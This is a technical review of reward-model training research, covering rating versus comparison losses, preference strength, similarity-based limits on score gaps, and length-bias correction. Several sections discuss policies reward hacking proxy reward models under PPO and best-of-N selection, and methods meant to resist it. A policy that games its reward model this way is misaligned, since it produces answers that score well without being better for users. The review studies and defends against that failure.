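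| Training | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, five aspects | 92.4 | 95.0 | 85.5 | 94.0 | 95.1 |
| Regression, helpfulness only | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Plain, from the helpfulness model | 92.7 | 98.9 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 95.4 |
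| Margin, from the helpfulness model | 93.0 | 98.3 | 83.8 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
| Scaled, from the helpfulness model | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that ratings and comparisons work about equally well (93.0 and 92.7) if the loss uses all the information in the label. The plain loss doesn't use the strength of the preference and scores 1.2 points lower than the scaled loss. The margin loss does use it, but scores no higher overall than the plain loss.

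Most of these differences are small for this benchmark, where sampling error on an overall score is about half a point. The researchers also tried three learning rates for each method, tested up to four checkpoints from each run, and reported the one that did best on RewardBench, which raises every figure somewhat. The five-aspect model had a further advantage because the researchers also chose its aspect weights on RewardBench, trying all of the roughly four million combinations of values from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1. It still scored below the model trained on helpfulness alone.

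On hard chat, five aspects did beat helpfulness alone, by 85.5% to 84.2%, a lead of about six of the category's 456 pairs. Finer distinctions should matter most in this category, but six pairs after a search over weights is very weak evidence for the extra scales.

The two methods also used different amounts of data. The regression models made two passes over all the rated answers, about 20,300. The Bradley-Terry models made one pass over pairs that contained only about 13,500 answers after near-ties were filtered out. Training a regression model took about three times as much computing time as training a Bradley-Terry model.

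Training on ratings first and comparisons second gave the best score, 93.7, up from 93.0 after the ratings stage. Reversing the order gave 92.2. To check whether the comparisons themselves helped, the researchers repeated the second stage with pairs derived from the helpfulness ratings, and the model scored 92.9. Comparisons can add information because a five-point scale hides differences. When two answers had the same helpfulness score, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. The size of the gain is uncertain, since removing 42 prompts that shared wording with RewardBench reduced the best score to 93.3.

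Policy training gave clearer evidence for collecting comparisons. DPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 40.4% on AlpacaEval when trained on preferences that annotators stated directly, against 32.6% when trained on preferences derived from ratings. The standard errors were 1.7 and 1.4 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The choice of loss made almost no difference to the policy, as DPO versions of the plain, margin and scaled losses reached 40.4%, 41.1% and 41.0% on AlpacaEval, and 52.8%, 52.6% and 52.9% on Arena-Hard. The scaled loss therefore showed an advantage only in reward-model accuracy, and the study did not use reinforcement learning to train policies against plain and scaled reward models that were otherwise identical.

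Annotators also explained each preference in writing. Models that Wang and colleagues trained to write such an explanation before choosing an answer scored 88.1, while models trained to output only the choice scored 90.0. The explanations were the most detailed kind of label, but here they were the least useful for accuracy. They were unstructured and covered fewer than 7,000 pairs, so more systematic comments might work better.

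### A larger dataset without aspect ratings

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, applied the method to 40,476 pairs, including pairs on science and programming and pairs in 13 languages other than English. They kept the three strengths of preference, the short written explanations and the filtering, but did not ask annotators for aspect ratings. They trained with the scaled loss without testing it again against the alternatives. They dropped RewardBench because top models were scoring above 95% and the formatting of some of its pairs revealed which answer was preferred.

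They used RM-Bench and JudgeBench instead. In RM-Bench, the wrong answer may differ from the right one by a single word and may be longer or better formatted. JudgeBench tests whether a model can pick the correct answer to difficult questions.

| Training data for Llama-3.3-70B | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 77.3 | 68.6 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, all | 78.5 | 68.9 |
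| HelpSteer3-Preference, English parts | 79.9 | 73.7 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, multilingual part | 82.4 | 69.4 |

The researchers had four times as much data, much of it labelled by specialists, but using all of it improved the scores only slightly. They got their best results from separate models for the English and multilingual parts. Answer length affected the English model's preferences much more than the multilingual model's. The English model preferred a correct short answer to an incorrect short one 84.6% of the time, but to an incorrect long one only 59.8% of the time. For the multilingual model, the figures were 84.7% and 78.3%.

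Yet the English model produced the better policy, which scored 87.0% on Arena-Hard, compared with 69.8% for the multilingual model's policy and 62.4% for the starting model. The best reward model from the 2024 study scored lower on RM-Bench than both, but its policy reached 80.7%. Part of this may reflect a shared bias toward long answers, which Arena-Hard doesn't correct for. Either way, a difference of a few points on a reward-model benchmark, which is the main evidence for the scaled loss, is a poor guide to how well the resulting policy will perform.

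### Training both kinds of score together

A developer may have many plain preferences but few aspect ratings. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, train one network on both. The network turns a prompt and answer into a vector, which is the input to two linear layers, called heads. One head outputs a single preference score and the other outputs the aspect scores. The training loss is the Bradley-Terry loss for the first head plus the squared error for the second. Each loss needs only one kind of label, so the two heads can learn from different prompts and answers.

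Both losses change the shared network, so the preference head can benefit from aspect ratings even if a developer ignores the aspect scores afterwards. Zhang and colleagues offer a theorem to explain this. If r_s is the preference score and r_m the average of the aspect scores, there are constants c and ε such that for every answer

r_m ≥ c × r_s − ε

Under the theorem, a high preference score guarantees a minimum average aspect score. The theorem assumes that the network's vectors have limited length and vary in every direction, that both heads have reached the minimum of their losses, and that the direction separating winners from losers correlates positively with the aspect ratings overall.

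The theorem guarantees only a minimum aspect average, so an answer with a higher preference score can still have a lower average. With c = 0.5 and ε = 0.4, preference scores of 3 and 2 guarantee averages of at least 1.1 and 0.6, but the actual averages could be 1.2 and 2.5. The average can also be high when one aspect scores very low, and with the HelpSteer2 scales, greater verbosity raises it. Most importantly, the vectors have bounded length, so both scores are bounded, and some large enough ε would satisfy the inequality for any two heads. The theorem is therefore informative only if ε is small, which has to be measured.

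A second theorem states that, given enough data, training both heads jointly gives each a lower error than training it alone. The theorem assumes that both sets of labels are evidence about the same underlying network parameters, so more labels help. Aspect ratings that move the network away from what raters prefer would violate this assumption.

Joint training improved both heads on RewardBench. With Gemma-2B, 40,000 preferences and the HelpSteer2 ratings, the preference head scored 71.0, against 64.2 for a plain Bradley-Terry model and 69.5 for the best of the other methods tested. With 400,000 preferences and aspect ratings from GPT-4, it scored 72.8 against 68.2. But on hard chat it scored 44.1 and 45.5 in these two settings, below the 50% expected from guessing. The aspect head gained more, rising from 66.0 to 79.9 on RewardBench and from 52.0 to 64.4 on RM-Bench with Mistral-7B and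 the smaller dataset.

In these comparisons, the joint model has more data than the baselines, because each baseline learns from only one of the two datasets. It also had more data in the comparison behind the claim that a 7-billion-parameter joint model outperforms a 70-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer2. The smaller model scored 89.0 to the larger model's 88.8, but it learned how to weight the aspects from 40,000 additional preferences.

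The experiment on distribution shift controls for this better. Zhang and colleagues trained the reward models on 80,000 preferences and used aspect ratings only for answers already in that set, so the joint model had extra labels but no extra text. They then used the reward models on prompts from a different collection, Unified-Feedback, to train a Gemma-2B policy with PPO and, in another test, for best-of-N selection with up to 405 answers per prompt. A separate 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model scored the results.

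The two existing methods designed to resist reward hacking each failed one test. GRM, which also trains the reward model to generate text, improved the gold score under PPO but lowered it in best-of-N selection as N grew. ODIN, which learns separate scores for quality and length, improved the gold score in best-of-N selection but lowered it under PPO. The jointly trained model improved the gold score in both tests, and using its preference head alone worked about as well as averaging the two heads. The results also support sharing the network. Averaging the scores of two separately trained models did worse than a plain Bradley-Terry model in best-of-N selection, because the separate aspect model was weak.

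With the stronger Mistral-7B as the reward model, neither plain Bradley-Terry nor GRM showed clear reward hacking on the new prompts, though joint training still gave higher gold scores. In another test, with training and test data from the same collection, the gold score under PPO rose and then fell with the plain model but kept rising with the joint model.

No person judged any of these policies. The gold model was trained on the full Unified-Feedback collection, so in the test without distribution shift it shares a source of labels with the reward models and may share their errors. The result under distribution shift is more convincing because the overlap is smaller, but it comes from only one small policy and one gold model.

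### Preference strength as a probability

The margin and scaled losses treat strength as the size of a difference in quality. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, treat it as the share of people who would prefer the first answer. A label Z is then a number between 0 and 1, for example 1 for "better", 0.75 for "slightly better" and 0.5 for a tie, and the loss is

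−Z × log σ(gap) − (1 − Z) × log σ(−gap)

where the gap is now the first answer's score minus the second's. With a gap of 0.8 and Z = 0.75, the loss is 0.75 × 0.37 + 0.25 × 1.17 = 0.57. It is lowest when the model's probability equals Z, which for 0.75 means a gap of 1.10. A "slightly better" label thus sets a target for the gap, and a tie sets the target at zero. The margin and scaled losses keep widening the gap at every strength. Developers can also limit gaps without such labels, by computing how similar two answers are.

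Most people can prefer the same answer even when it is only slightly better. If two answers are identical except for a spelling mistake, nearly everyone will prefer the correct one, but only slightly. A rater following the HelpSteer guidelines would choose the lowest preference strength, while the label on the probability scale should be close to 1. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer that answer.

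Their theory assumes that labels are unbiased, meaning that the average label for a pair equals the true share of people who prefer the first answer. Finer labels then have the same average as binary ones but less noise. Suppose 80% of people prefer the first answer. A binary label is 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, which gives a variance of 0.16. With ties allowed, an unbiased label can be 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 with probability 0.4. The mean is still 0.8, but the variance drops to 0.06. Liu and colleagues prove that the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a model can fit random noise, is never higher with unbiased finer labels than with binary ones. A lower value gives a tighter bound on the error for new pairs but doesn't guarantee a lower error.

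The researchers tested this by simulation. A 27-billion-parameter reward model assigned a probability to each of 80,000 pairs, and they drew labels from these probabilities on scales with two, three or five levels. They also trained on the probabilities themselves. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, averaged over five runs. The training data came from a different source.

| Labels | Llama-3.2-1B (%) | Gemma-2-2B (%) |
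|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7 | 82.4 |
| Three levels | 80.2 | 85.8 |
| Five levels | 81.0 | 85.8 |
| Exact probabilities | 81.9 | 87.0 |

Adding a middle option produced most of the gain. Going from three levels to five added 0.8 points for Llama and nothing for Gemma. On held-out pairs from the training collection, the results for all the scales were within half a point of each other.

The simulated labels were unbiased by construction, so the experiment doesn't show whether human annotators can use such a scale without bias. The two-level labels were also noisy, because each was a single random draw. Combining three annotators' votes removes some of that noise, so a dataset labeled that way would probably gain less from a finer scale.

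In a second experiment, the researchers held the number of pairs at 32,768 and varied the share of ties. Adding ties did not consistently improve accuracy. Gemma's RewardBench accuracy was 83.2% with no ties, 84.9% with 25%, 82.8% with 50% and 82.4% with 75%, and Llama's accuracy also varied without a clear trend. Training only on ties failed because a model can fit them perfectly by giving every answer the same score. But replacing half the clear preferences with ties did little harm, which suggests that ties are worth keeping when they would otherwise be discarded. HelpSteer2-Preference discarded 22% of its pairs because the annotators' preferences averaged to about zero. Under the probability reading, those pairs are valid examples of answers that divide opinion.

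### When overall ratings predict better

Aspect labels can also make a reward model worse. In *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested them on about 5,000 images generated from 1,300 text prompts. Nine people rated each image from 1 to 4 for how well it suited a purpose such as a T-shirt or a presentation, and the average rating was the score to predict.

One reward model predicted this score directly. The other first predicted up to twelve attributes and then combined them in a sum with learned weights. Eight attributes described the image, including whether it was photorealistic, distorted or funny. The other four described how well its objects, actions, relations and other details matched the prompt.

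The direct model predicted held-out human ratings better than the attribute-based model when both were trained on the same number of images. It also did better at equal labeling cost, if each attribute label costs as much as an overall rating, as the researchers assumed. Using both groups of attributes worked better than using only the image attributes, but worse than using none.

In a second experiment, Collins and colleagues built an artificial score from known attributes, and this time fine-grained labels helped. The reversal suggests that the value of aspect labels depends on whether they cover what people care about and whether the model combines them correctly.

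Three features of the first experiment limit what it shows about language models:

- No person labelled the attributes. A multimodal model, PaLI, rated the image qualities, and an automatic question-answering system checked the match with the prompt. The result may reflect errors in those labels. It is still relevant to text, where developers often use a language model to rate aspects.
- Both reward models worked from fixed embeddings, which are numerical summaries of the image and prompt produced by other networks. If a summary omitted distorted hands, no amount of labelling could teach the model to detect them. Text reward models usually retrain the whole network, so aspect labels can change what it represents.
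- The final score was a weighted sum of the attributes and nothing else. It couldn't express that humour might help a T-shirt only if the image is also clear, or include any quality missing from the list. The direct model could use everything in the embeddings.

CH-Wang and colleagues found that marking spans in text added little to annotators' time, so the equal-cost assumption is harsher than that evidence supports. But cost doesn't explain the main result, because the direct model also performed better with equal numbers of images.

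The restriction to a weighted sum is the part most likely to apply in other settings. The 2023 question-answering policy, which was also rewarded on a fixed list of aspects, was not clearly preferred overall. The restriction affects HelpSteer2 less, because helpfulness is itself an overall rating. Joint training avoids it, because the preference head takes its input directly from the shared network rather than from the aspect scores. A developer who plans to build the reward from aspects alone can first have people rate a few hundred answers on each aspect and overall, then check how well the aspect ratings predict the overall one.

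## Limiting score gaps between similar answers

A reward model can learn roughly how far apart two scores should be from ratings or stated preference strengths. But most preference datasets record only which answer won, so the Bradley-Terry loss keeps widening the score gap even between nearly identical answers. If two such answers score 1 and 6, training strongly pushes the policy towards the higher-scoring one, even though a reader might hardly notice the difference.

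Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed PCRM in *Prior Constraints-based Reward Model Training for Aligning Large Language Models*. The method limits the score gap between two answers. It computes the limit from their texts and sets a lower limit when the answers are more similar. The prior knowledge here is the designer's assumption that similar answers deserve similar scores.

Earlier work instead set a target minimum for the score gap. Llama 2 based this minimum on annotators' labels of how strongly they preferred one answer. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) calculated preference strength automatically. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) used GPT-4 to label it, which raised reward-model accuracy by 0.9 to 1.3 points.

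### The ceiling and the loss

PCRM calculates the ceiling, Δ*, from a similarity between 0 and 1:

Δ* = β₁ / (similarity + β₂) + β₃

The constant β₁ controls how fast the ceiling rises as similarity falls, β₂ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and β₃ moves every ceiling up or down. In the length version, similarity is the shorter answer's length divided by the longer one's, and β₁, β₂ and β₃ are 10, 0.001 and −5. Answers of 90 and 100 tokens have a similarity of 0.9, so their ceiling is 10/(0.9 + 0.001) − 5, or about 6.1.

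The cosine version roughly compares the meaning of the answers. BERT, a Google model that turns text into vectors, encodes each answer together with the prompt. The similarity is 1 − θ/π, where θ is the angle between the two vectors in radians, so it is 1 if they point the same way and 0.5 if they are at right angles. This version uses the constants 20, 0.001 and −15.

Let Δ be the winner's score minus the loser's. PCRM adds a second term to the Bradley-Terry loss:

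L = −log σ(Δ) − log σ(Δ* − Δ)

The slope of this loss with respect to the gap is

dL/dΔ = −σ(−Δ) + σ(Δ − Δ*)

The first part is the ordinary Bradley-Terry slope, which is always negative and would widen the gap on its own. The second part is always positive and narrows the gap. They cancel when σ(Δ − Δ*) = σ(−Δ). Since σ is strictly increasing, that requires Δ − Δ* = −Δ, or Δ = Δ*/2. Training therefore moves the gap toward half the ceiling, from above or below.

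| Similarity | Ceiling, length version | Resting gap | Preference probability at rest | Ceiling, cosine version | Resting gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 92.4% | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 6.1 | 3.05 | 95.5% | 7.2 | 3.6 |
| 0.7 | 9.3 | 4.6 | 99.0% | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| 0.5 | 15.0 | 7.5 | 99.9% | 24.9 | 12.5 |

The fourth column gives the Bradley-Terry probability for the length version's resting gap. Even answers of equal length can settle about 2.5 points apart, which implies that 92% of raters would choose the winner. That limit is loose for answers that are supposed to be nearly interchangeable.

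The ceiling also has little effect until the score gap is large. With a ceiling of 6.1 and a gap of 0.8, PCRM's slope is −0.305, compared with −0.310 under the plain loss. At a gap of 5, the plain slope is −0.007 and PCRM's is +0.243. PCRM thus barely changes training on misranked pairs and mainly limits the gap for pairs that the model already separates widely.

Disagreement between raters also limits gaps. If 70% of raters prefer one answer and the data reflect that split, the plain loss is lowest at a gap of 0.85. A ceiling of 5 lowers this only to about 0.80. Gaps keep growing when a model can memorise individual labels, which is more likely with repeated passes through the data. Zhou and colleagues trained for three passes and kept whichever of the three checkpoints did best on validation data, so PCRM may partly be a remedy for overfitting.

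### Is the probability argument sound?

Zhou and colleagues derive the loss from the probability that the gap lies between zero and the ceiling. They calculate this by multiplying the probability that it is above zero by the probability that it is below the ceiling. This is valid only if the two events are independent, but both depend on the same gap. A larger gap is more likely to be above zero and less likely to be below the ceiling.

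The mistake turns out to be harmless. The Bradley-Terry model is equivalent to adding random noise with a logistic distribution to the gap and asking whether the result is above zero. The exact probability that the noisy gap lies between zero and the ceiling is

σ(Δ) − σ(Δ − Δ*) = σ(Δ) × σ(Δ* − Δ) × (1 − e^−Δ*)

The last factor depends only on the ceiling, which training doesn't change, so the exact loss has the same slope and resting gap as PCRM's loss. For a gap of 3.05 and a ceiling of 6.1, the product is 0.912 and the exact probability is 0.910.

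The weaker part of the argument is its assumption about what was observed. A rater who prefers answer A provides evidence that the noisy gap was above zero, but no evidence about whether it was below 6.1. PCRM trains as though every rater had reported both. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) criticises the margin and scaled losses because neither comes with a model of how people assign strength labels. PCRM does have a consistent probability model, but the designer supplies half of the data in it, so whether the ceiling helps is an empirical question.

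### Results in dialogue and summarization

The dialogue experiment used AlpacaFarm, with 10,000 preference pairs for the reward model and 805 test instructions for the policy. The summarization experiment used Reddit posts and OpenAI's human comparisons of summaries. GPT-4 compared each policy's answers with reference answers in both tasks, and PandaLM, a smaller judge, did the same for dialogue. Besides the two versions of PCRM, Zhou and colleagues tested random ceilings and one fixed ceiling for all pairs.

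| Reward model | Dialogue accuracy (%) | Dialogue, GPT-4 wins (%) | Dialogue, PandaLM wins (%) | Summary accuracy (%) | Summaries, GPT-4 wins (%) | Summaries, ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | | 55.77 | 65.75 | | 41.83 | 22.93 |
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 54.93 | 60.13 | 72.73 | 72.20 | 70.53 | 25.10 |
| Random ceilings | 54.13 | 59.75 | 70.81 | 71.70 | 50.53 | 24.03 |
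| Fixed ceiling | 54.40 | 60.71 | 69.34 | 71.70 | 52.21 | 24.87 |
| Length ceiling | 55.87 | 62.30 | 73.52 | 72.50 | 71.87 | 22.76 |
| Cosine ceiling | 56.53 | 62.61 | 75.91 | 72.60 | 72.52 | 25.97 |

The cosine version raised the GPT-4 win rate in dialogue by 2.48 points, or 20 of the 805 prompts. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points. If the verdicts on the two policies are independent, the difference has a standard error of about 2.4 points and a 95% interval from −2.3 to +7.2. The interval should be narrower because both policies answered the same prompts, but even with a correlation of 0.5 between the verdicts, it would include zero, running from −0.9 to +5.9. With independent verdicts, it would take about 6,000 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size.

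The gain in summarization is 1.99 points. Zhou and colleagues tested on a random tenth of their data, but it is unclear whether they sampled the posts or only the comparisons used to measure accuracy. The standard error of the difference is about 2.5 points if they used 650 posts and 0.8 if they used 6,500, so the gain could be noise or a real effect of the reward model.

The accuracy results for the reward models are no more conclusive. All five dialogue accuracies correspond to whole numbers of correct choices out of 750, which suggests a test set of about that size. If so, the cosine version got 12 more pairs right than the plain model, and each accuracy has a standard error of 1.8 points. The plain model was only 5 points better than guessing, so its score gaps were weak evidence of quality, with or without a limit on their size.

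Zhou and colleagues also added the ceiling to DPO, which takes its scores from the policy's own probabilities. The GPT-4 win rate rose from 60.96% to 63.91% with cosine similarity, and to 61.11% with length. The larger gain has a standard error of about 2.4 points. It is also unclear how often the ceiling mattered, because with β at 0.1, a common choice, a gap of 2.5 means that training has multiplied the odds between the two answers by e²⁵, or about 70 billion.

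The best argument for the method is that both versions beat the plain loss in every judged comparison, with either judge, in both tasks and with DPO. In dialogue, the researchers also generated answers three times at each of several sampling temperatures, and the cosine version always had a higher average PandaLM score than the plain loss. However, these results share prompts and training data, and repeated generation doesn't measure how much separately trained policies would differ. The win rates also aren't corrected for answer length.

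### The controls and the constants

Random and fixed ceilings are meant to test whether the similarity information matters or any limit would work. Both lowered accuracy slightly. In dialogue, the fixed ceiling raised the GPT-4 win rate by 0.6 points and lowered the PandaLM win rate by 3.4. In summarization, both controls trailed the plain loss by 18 to 20 points.

That collapse is hard to attribute to missing similarity information, because the two reward models' accuracy fell by only half a point. A different reward scale may have disrupted PPO, or the ceilings may have been far too tight. Zhou and colleagues don't report the fixed ceiling or the range of the random ones. A fairer control would calculate the usual ceilings and then shuffle them among the pairs, which would remove only their connection with similarity.

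The results also depend on the constants. Zhou and colleagues tried ten combinations of β₁ and β₃ with cosine similarity. Accuracy ranged from 52.26% to 56.53%, and six of the ten settings did worse than the plain loss. The average was 54.74%, slightly below the plain model's 54.93%. With β₁ kept at 20, changing β₃ from −15 to −13 lowered accuracy to 53.73%, and changing it to −17 lowered accuracy to 54.80%. The best setting's 56.53% is also the paper's main reported accuracy, so the researchers appear to have chosen the constants on the test pairs.

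Results with length were less sensitive to the choice of constants. Nine of the ten settings beat the plain loss by less than a point. The tenth, with constants 10 and −9, scored 51.60%. It caps the score gap between answers of equal length at about 1, with a resting gap of 0.5, so tight limits can clearly interfere with learning the order of the answers.

In summarization, the length version lowered ROUGE-L, a word-overlap score, from 25.10 to 22.76, slightly below the starting model's 22.93. But it improved BARTScore, which uses a language model to assess the summary, from −5.17 to −4.90 (higher is better). The cosine similarity version raised ROUGE-L and lowered BARTScore. Zhou and colleagues attribute the conflict to the weak relation between these scores and human judgement. This is plausible, but it leaves GPT-4's judgements as the only evidence that the summaries improved, and no person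 judged them.

### Would rescaling the rewards do the same?

Zhou and colleagues propose PCRM because the scale of reward scores is uncontrolled. Dividing every score by a constant would be a simpler fix for scale alone. In PPO with a KL penalty, halving the rewards gives the same optimal policy as keeping them and doubling the KL coefficient β. A reward model with smaller gaps therefore keeps the policy closer to its starting point, which could explain some of PCRM's gain. In GRPO, dividing by the spread of the group's scores removes their common scale. The relative sizes of the updates then depend on the normalised gaps, as *RRC* (2026) shows.

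Rescaling can't reproduce everything PCRM does, because dividing all scores by the same number leaves the ratios between gaps unchanged. PCRM's resting gaps are 7.5 at a length ratio of 0.5 and 3.05 at 0.9, a ratio of about 2.5 to 1. Its distinctive claim is about relative gaps, so testing it requires a baseline with the same overall scale. A developer could divide the plain model's scores so that their spread on sampled answers matches PCRM's, then train a policy on each set of scores. Zhou and colleagues did not run this comparison.

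Other experiments with scale provide only indirect evidence. *Magistral* (2025) found no significant difference between normalising advantages within a prompt, within a batch or not at all, but it was training a reasoning model, and rewards for checkable problems already have a limited range. *BaseReward* (2025) tested a penalty that centres the two scores of a pair around zero and left it out of the final recipe. The penalty applies to the sum of the two scores, so it doesn't limit the gap between them. For example, scores of 3 and −3 incur no penalty.

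### When one word reverses the answer

Two answers can be very similar even when the difference between them matters most. Suppose one answer says that Michael Collins stayed in orbit during Apollo 11, and another is identical except that it names Buzz Aldrin. Their lengths are about equal, so under the length version their scores can settle only 2.5 points apart. If raters prefer the correct answer to a copy padded to twice its length with harmless facts about the rocket, that gap can settle at 7.5 points, so the limit allows three times as large a penalty for padding as for a false name.

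Embeddings have a similar problem, and it is worse here because BERT encodes the shared prompt with each answer. *RMSWeb* (2026), which trains agents to use websites, notes that general text similarity remains high when a web address contains the wrong date or when "100" becomes "1000". It therefore compares the fields that matter to the task, such as the element to click or the destination, and uses text similarity only within a matching field. A reward model for factuality could likewise compare names, dates and quantities before capping the score gap.

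How much this matters depends on the data. When two answers differ mostly in wording, high similarity is a reasonable sign that they differ little in quality. For reasoning, *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) points out that the crucial comparisons are between correct solutions and plausible near-misses. PCRM was tested on general instructions and summaries, and the overall results don't show what happened to pairs with a single decisive error.

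### Later methods give similar pairs more weight

Recent research on automatic gap adjustment mostly starts from the opposite concern, that reward models learn too little from similar answers. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, trace this to the Bradley-Terry update. For the final linear layer, the size of the update is

σ(−Δ) × ‖h_A − h_B‖

where h_A and h_B are the vectors that represent the two answers. The first factor measures the model's error, and the second is the distance between the vectors. If two pairs both have a gap of zero but distances of 2 and 20, their updates have sizes 1 and 10, although the model is equally unsure about both. The same layer computes the gap from h_A − h_B, so a reward model can't separate two answers widely unless it represents them differently or its layer has large weights. This already restrains gaps to some extent.

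Their method, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by the running average distance divided by that pair's distance. With a running average of 10, the two updates above both become 5. Across two small base models and two datasets, NormBT raised the RewardBench average by 1.2 to 1.7 points and reasoning accuracy by 3.3 to 7.6 points. It also did better in best-of-N selection, as judged by a larger reward model. Xie and colleagues did not train a policy with it.

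Replacing PCRM's distance measure with cosine similarity gave 71.88% accuracy, slightly below the plain loss at 72.25%, so the gain depended on the similarity measure. A regulariser that discourages extreme rewards across a batch scored 72.23%, so controlling the scale in that way did not improve accuracy.

Li, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *APLOT*, also put more emphasis on similar answers, but do so by subtracting a margin from the gap inside the loss. Each margin is built from costs of the form

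0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × (1 − σ(gap))

The cost is 0.61 for a pair of answers with similarity 0.9 and a score gap of 0.8, and 0.27 for a pair with similarity 0.5 and a gap of 3. APLOT compares each winning answer with all the losing answers in the batch and weights these costs using optimal transport, which matches two distributions at the lowest total cost. One weakness is that some of these comparisons are between answers to different prompts, and Bradley-Terry score differences have no fixed meaning across prompts.

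With 40,000 preferences and Gemma-2B, APLOT scored 74.1% on RewardBench, against 64.5% for the plain loss and 66.1% for a fixed margin of 1. The researchers took the baseline figures from an earlier study. They also trained policies with PPO. The policy trained against APLOT averaged 58.55% on nine benchmarks, compared with 56.94% for one trained against Skywork, an established reward model. Most of these benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning rather than which answers people would prefer.

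*ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) sets the margin to the reward model's text-prediction loss on the losing answer minus its loss on the winning one. Near-identical answers usually have similar losses, so the margin is near zero unless the changed word is surprising. In role-playing dialogue, the margin alone raised agreement with human labels from 56.5% to 65.0% on consistency with the character's background, and from 55.1% to 61.5% on the character's appeal. Continuing to train the model on text prediction raised these figures to 68.6% and 66.4%. The published formula sums the losses over tokens, so a longer losing answer tends to increase the margin. Averaging over tokens would avoid this.

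A small score gap may indicate a subtle but important error or a nearly arbitrary label, and these methods handle such pairs differently. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) gives more weight to small-gap pairs and less to pairs that the model already separates well, which improved results on the one summarization task tested. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) treats small-gap pairs more cautiously because their labels may be ambiguous. *SP^2DPO* (2026) instead uses a language model to assess each pair's meaning before training and fixes how strongly to enforce the preference. This could distinguish a wrong name from a change of wording if the language model notices the error.

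Better accuracy on subtle pairs doesn't guarantee a better policy. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) used labels marking which of two preferences was stronger, and varied how often weak preferences appeared in training. Giving weak preferences equal representation raised test accuracy about 8 points above the nearest baseline, but the model made more mistakes on strong preferences and its written answers were worse than with random sampling. Weak preferences are not the same as similar texts, but the result is a reason to test the policies trained with NormBT and APLOT as well as the methods' accuracy on pairs.

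PCRM and NormBT could in principle work together, since NormBT strengthens learning on pairs of similar answers that the model gets wrong and PCRM limits score gaps that are already wide. No independent study appears to have repeated PCRM's experiments, and neither Xie and colleagues nor Li and colleagues include it among their main baselines. The case for limiting score gaps by similarity therefore still depends on the 2024 results, whose gains in dialogue are within sampling error.

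## Correcting known biases and building on an earlier reward estimate

Limits on score gaps rely on the general assumption that similar answers deserve similar scores. Designers often know something more specific. If they know that length, formatting or agreement with the user shouldn't earn reward by itself, they can remove that feature's effect from the score. If they already have a reward that is roughly right, they can start from it and adjust it with new preferences. Both approaches can do harm when the designer's belief is wrong, and researchers have tested this less often than the benefits.

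### Taking length out of the score

The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each token. At 0.001 per token, a 300-token answer loses 0.3, whether its length comes from padding or from steps the reader needs. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with this penalty. The model's average over nine benchmarks fell from 62.8 to 61.4, and its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 83.9% to 76.0%. A second starting model improved slightly.

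ODIN (2024) estimates the effect of length instead of setting it in advance. Its reward model has two heads on a shared network, and the Bradley-Terry loss uses the sum of their scores. Extra loss terms encourage the length head's scores to correlate with length and the quality head's scores not to. After training, the developer discards the length head and trains the policy on the quality head. If the full model scores a padded answer 1.0 higher than another answer and the length head accounts for 0.7 of that gap, the quality head scores it only 0.3 higher. In the joint-training experiments with aspect ratings, ODIN resisted reward hacking in best-of-N selection but not under PPO.

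Correlation measures only straight-line relationships. If answers of 100, 200 and 300 tokens score 0, 1 and 0, the correlation between length and score is zero, even though length determines the score.

### Making the bias hard to predict

Li and colleagues' method, DIR, uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another and is zero only if the two are independent. The objective is to maximise

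I(preference; prompt and answers) − λ × I(preference; attribute)

where the attribute is the feature that should not count and λ sets the strength of the correction. Maximising a standard lower bound on the first term is the same as minimising the Bradley-Terry loss. For the second term, Li and colleagues train a small auxiliary classifier, q, to predict the attribute from the reward model's internal representation. For length, the label b is 1 if the winning answer is longer and 0 otherwise, and the input h is the winner's vector minus the loser's. Over a batch of B pairs, the penalty is

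λ × (1/B) Σ_i [log q(b_i | h_i) − (1/B) Σ_j log q(b_j | h_i)]

The first logarithm is high when the classifier predicts pair i's own label well. The second part subtracts how well the same prediction fits the batch's labels on average. Suppose the winner is longer in half the pairs, and for one such pair the classifier gives "longer" a probability of 0.8. The bracket is ln 0.8 − (0.5 × ln 0.8 + 0.5 × ln 0.2) = 0.69. If the classifier can do no better than 0.5, the bracket is zero. Training alternates between improving the classifier and changing the reward model so that the classifier does worse. The paper prints the penalty with the opposite sign, so minimising it as written would make the attribute easier to predict.

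A low penalty is reassuring only if the classifier is good, because a weak one may miss remaining information. A developer can check for any that remains by training a new classifier on the finished reward model.

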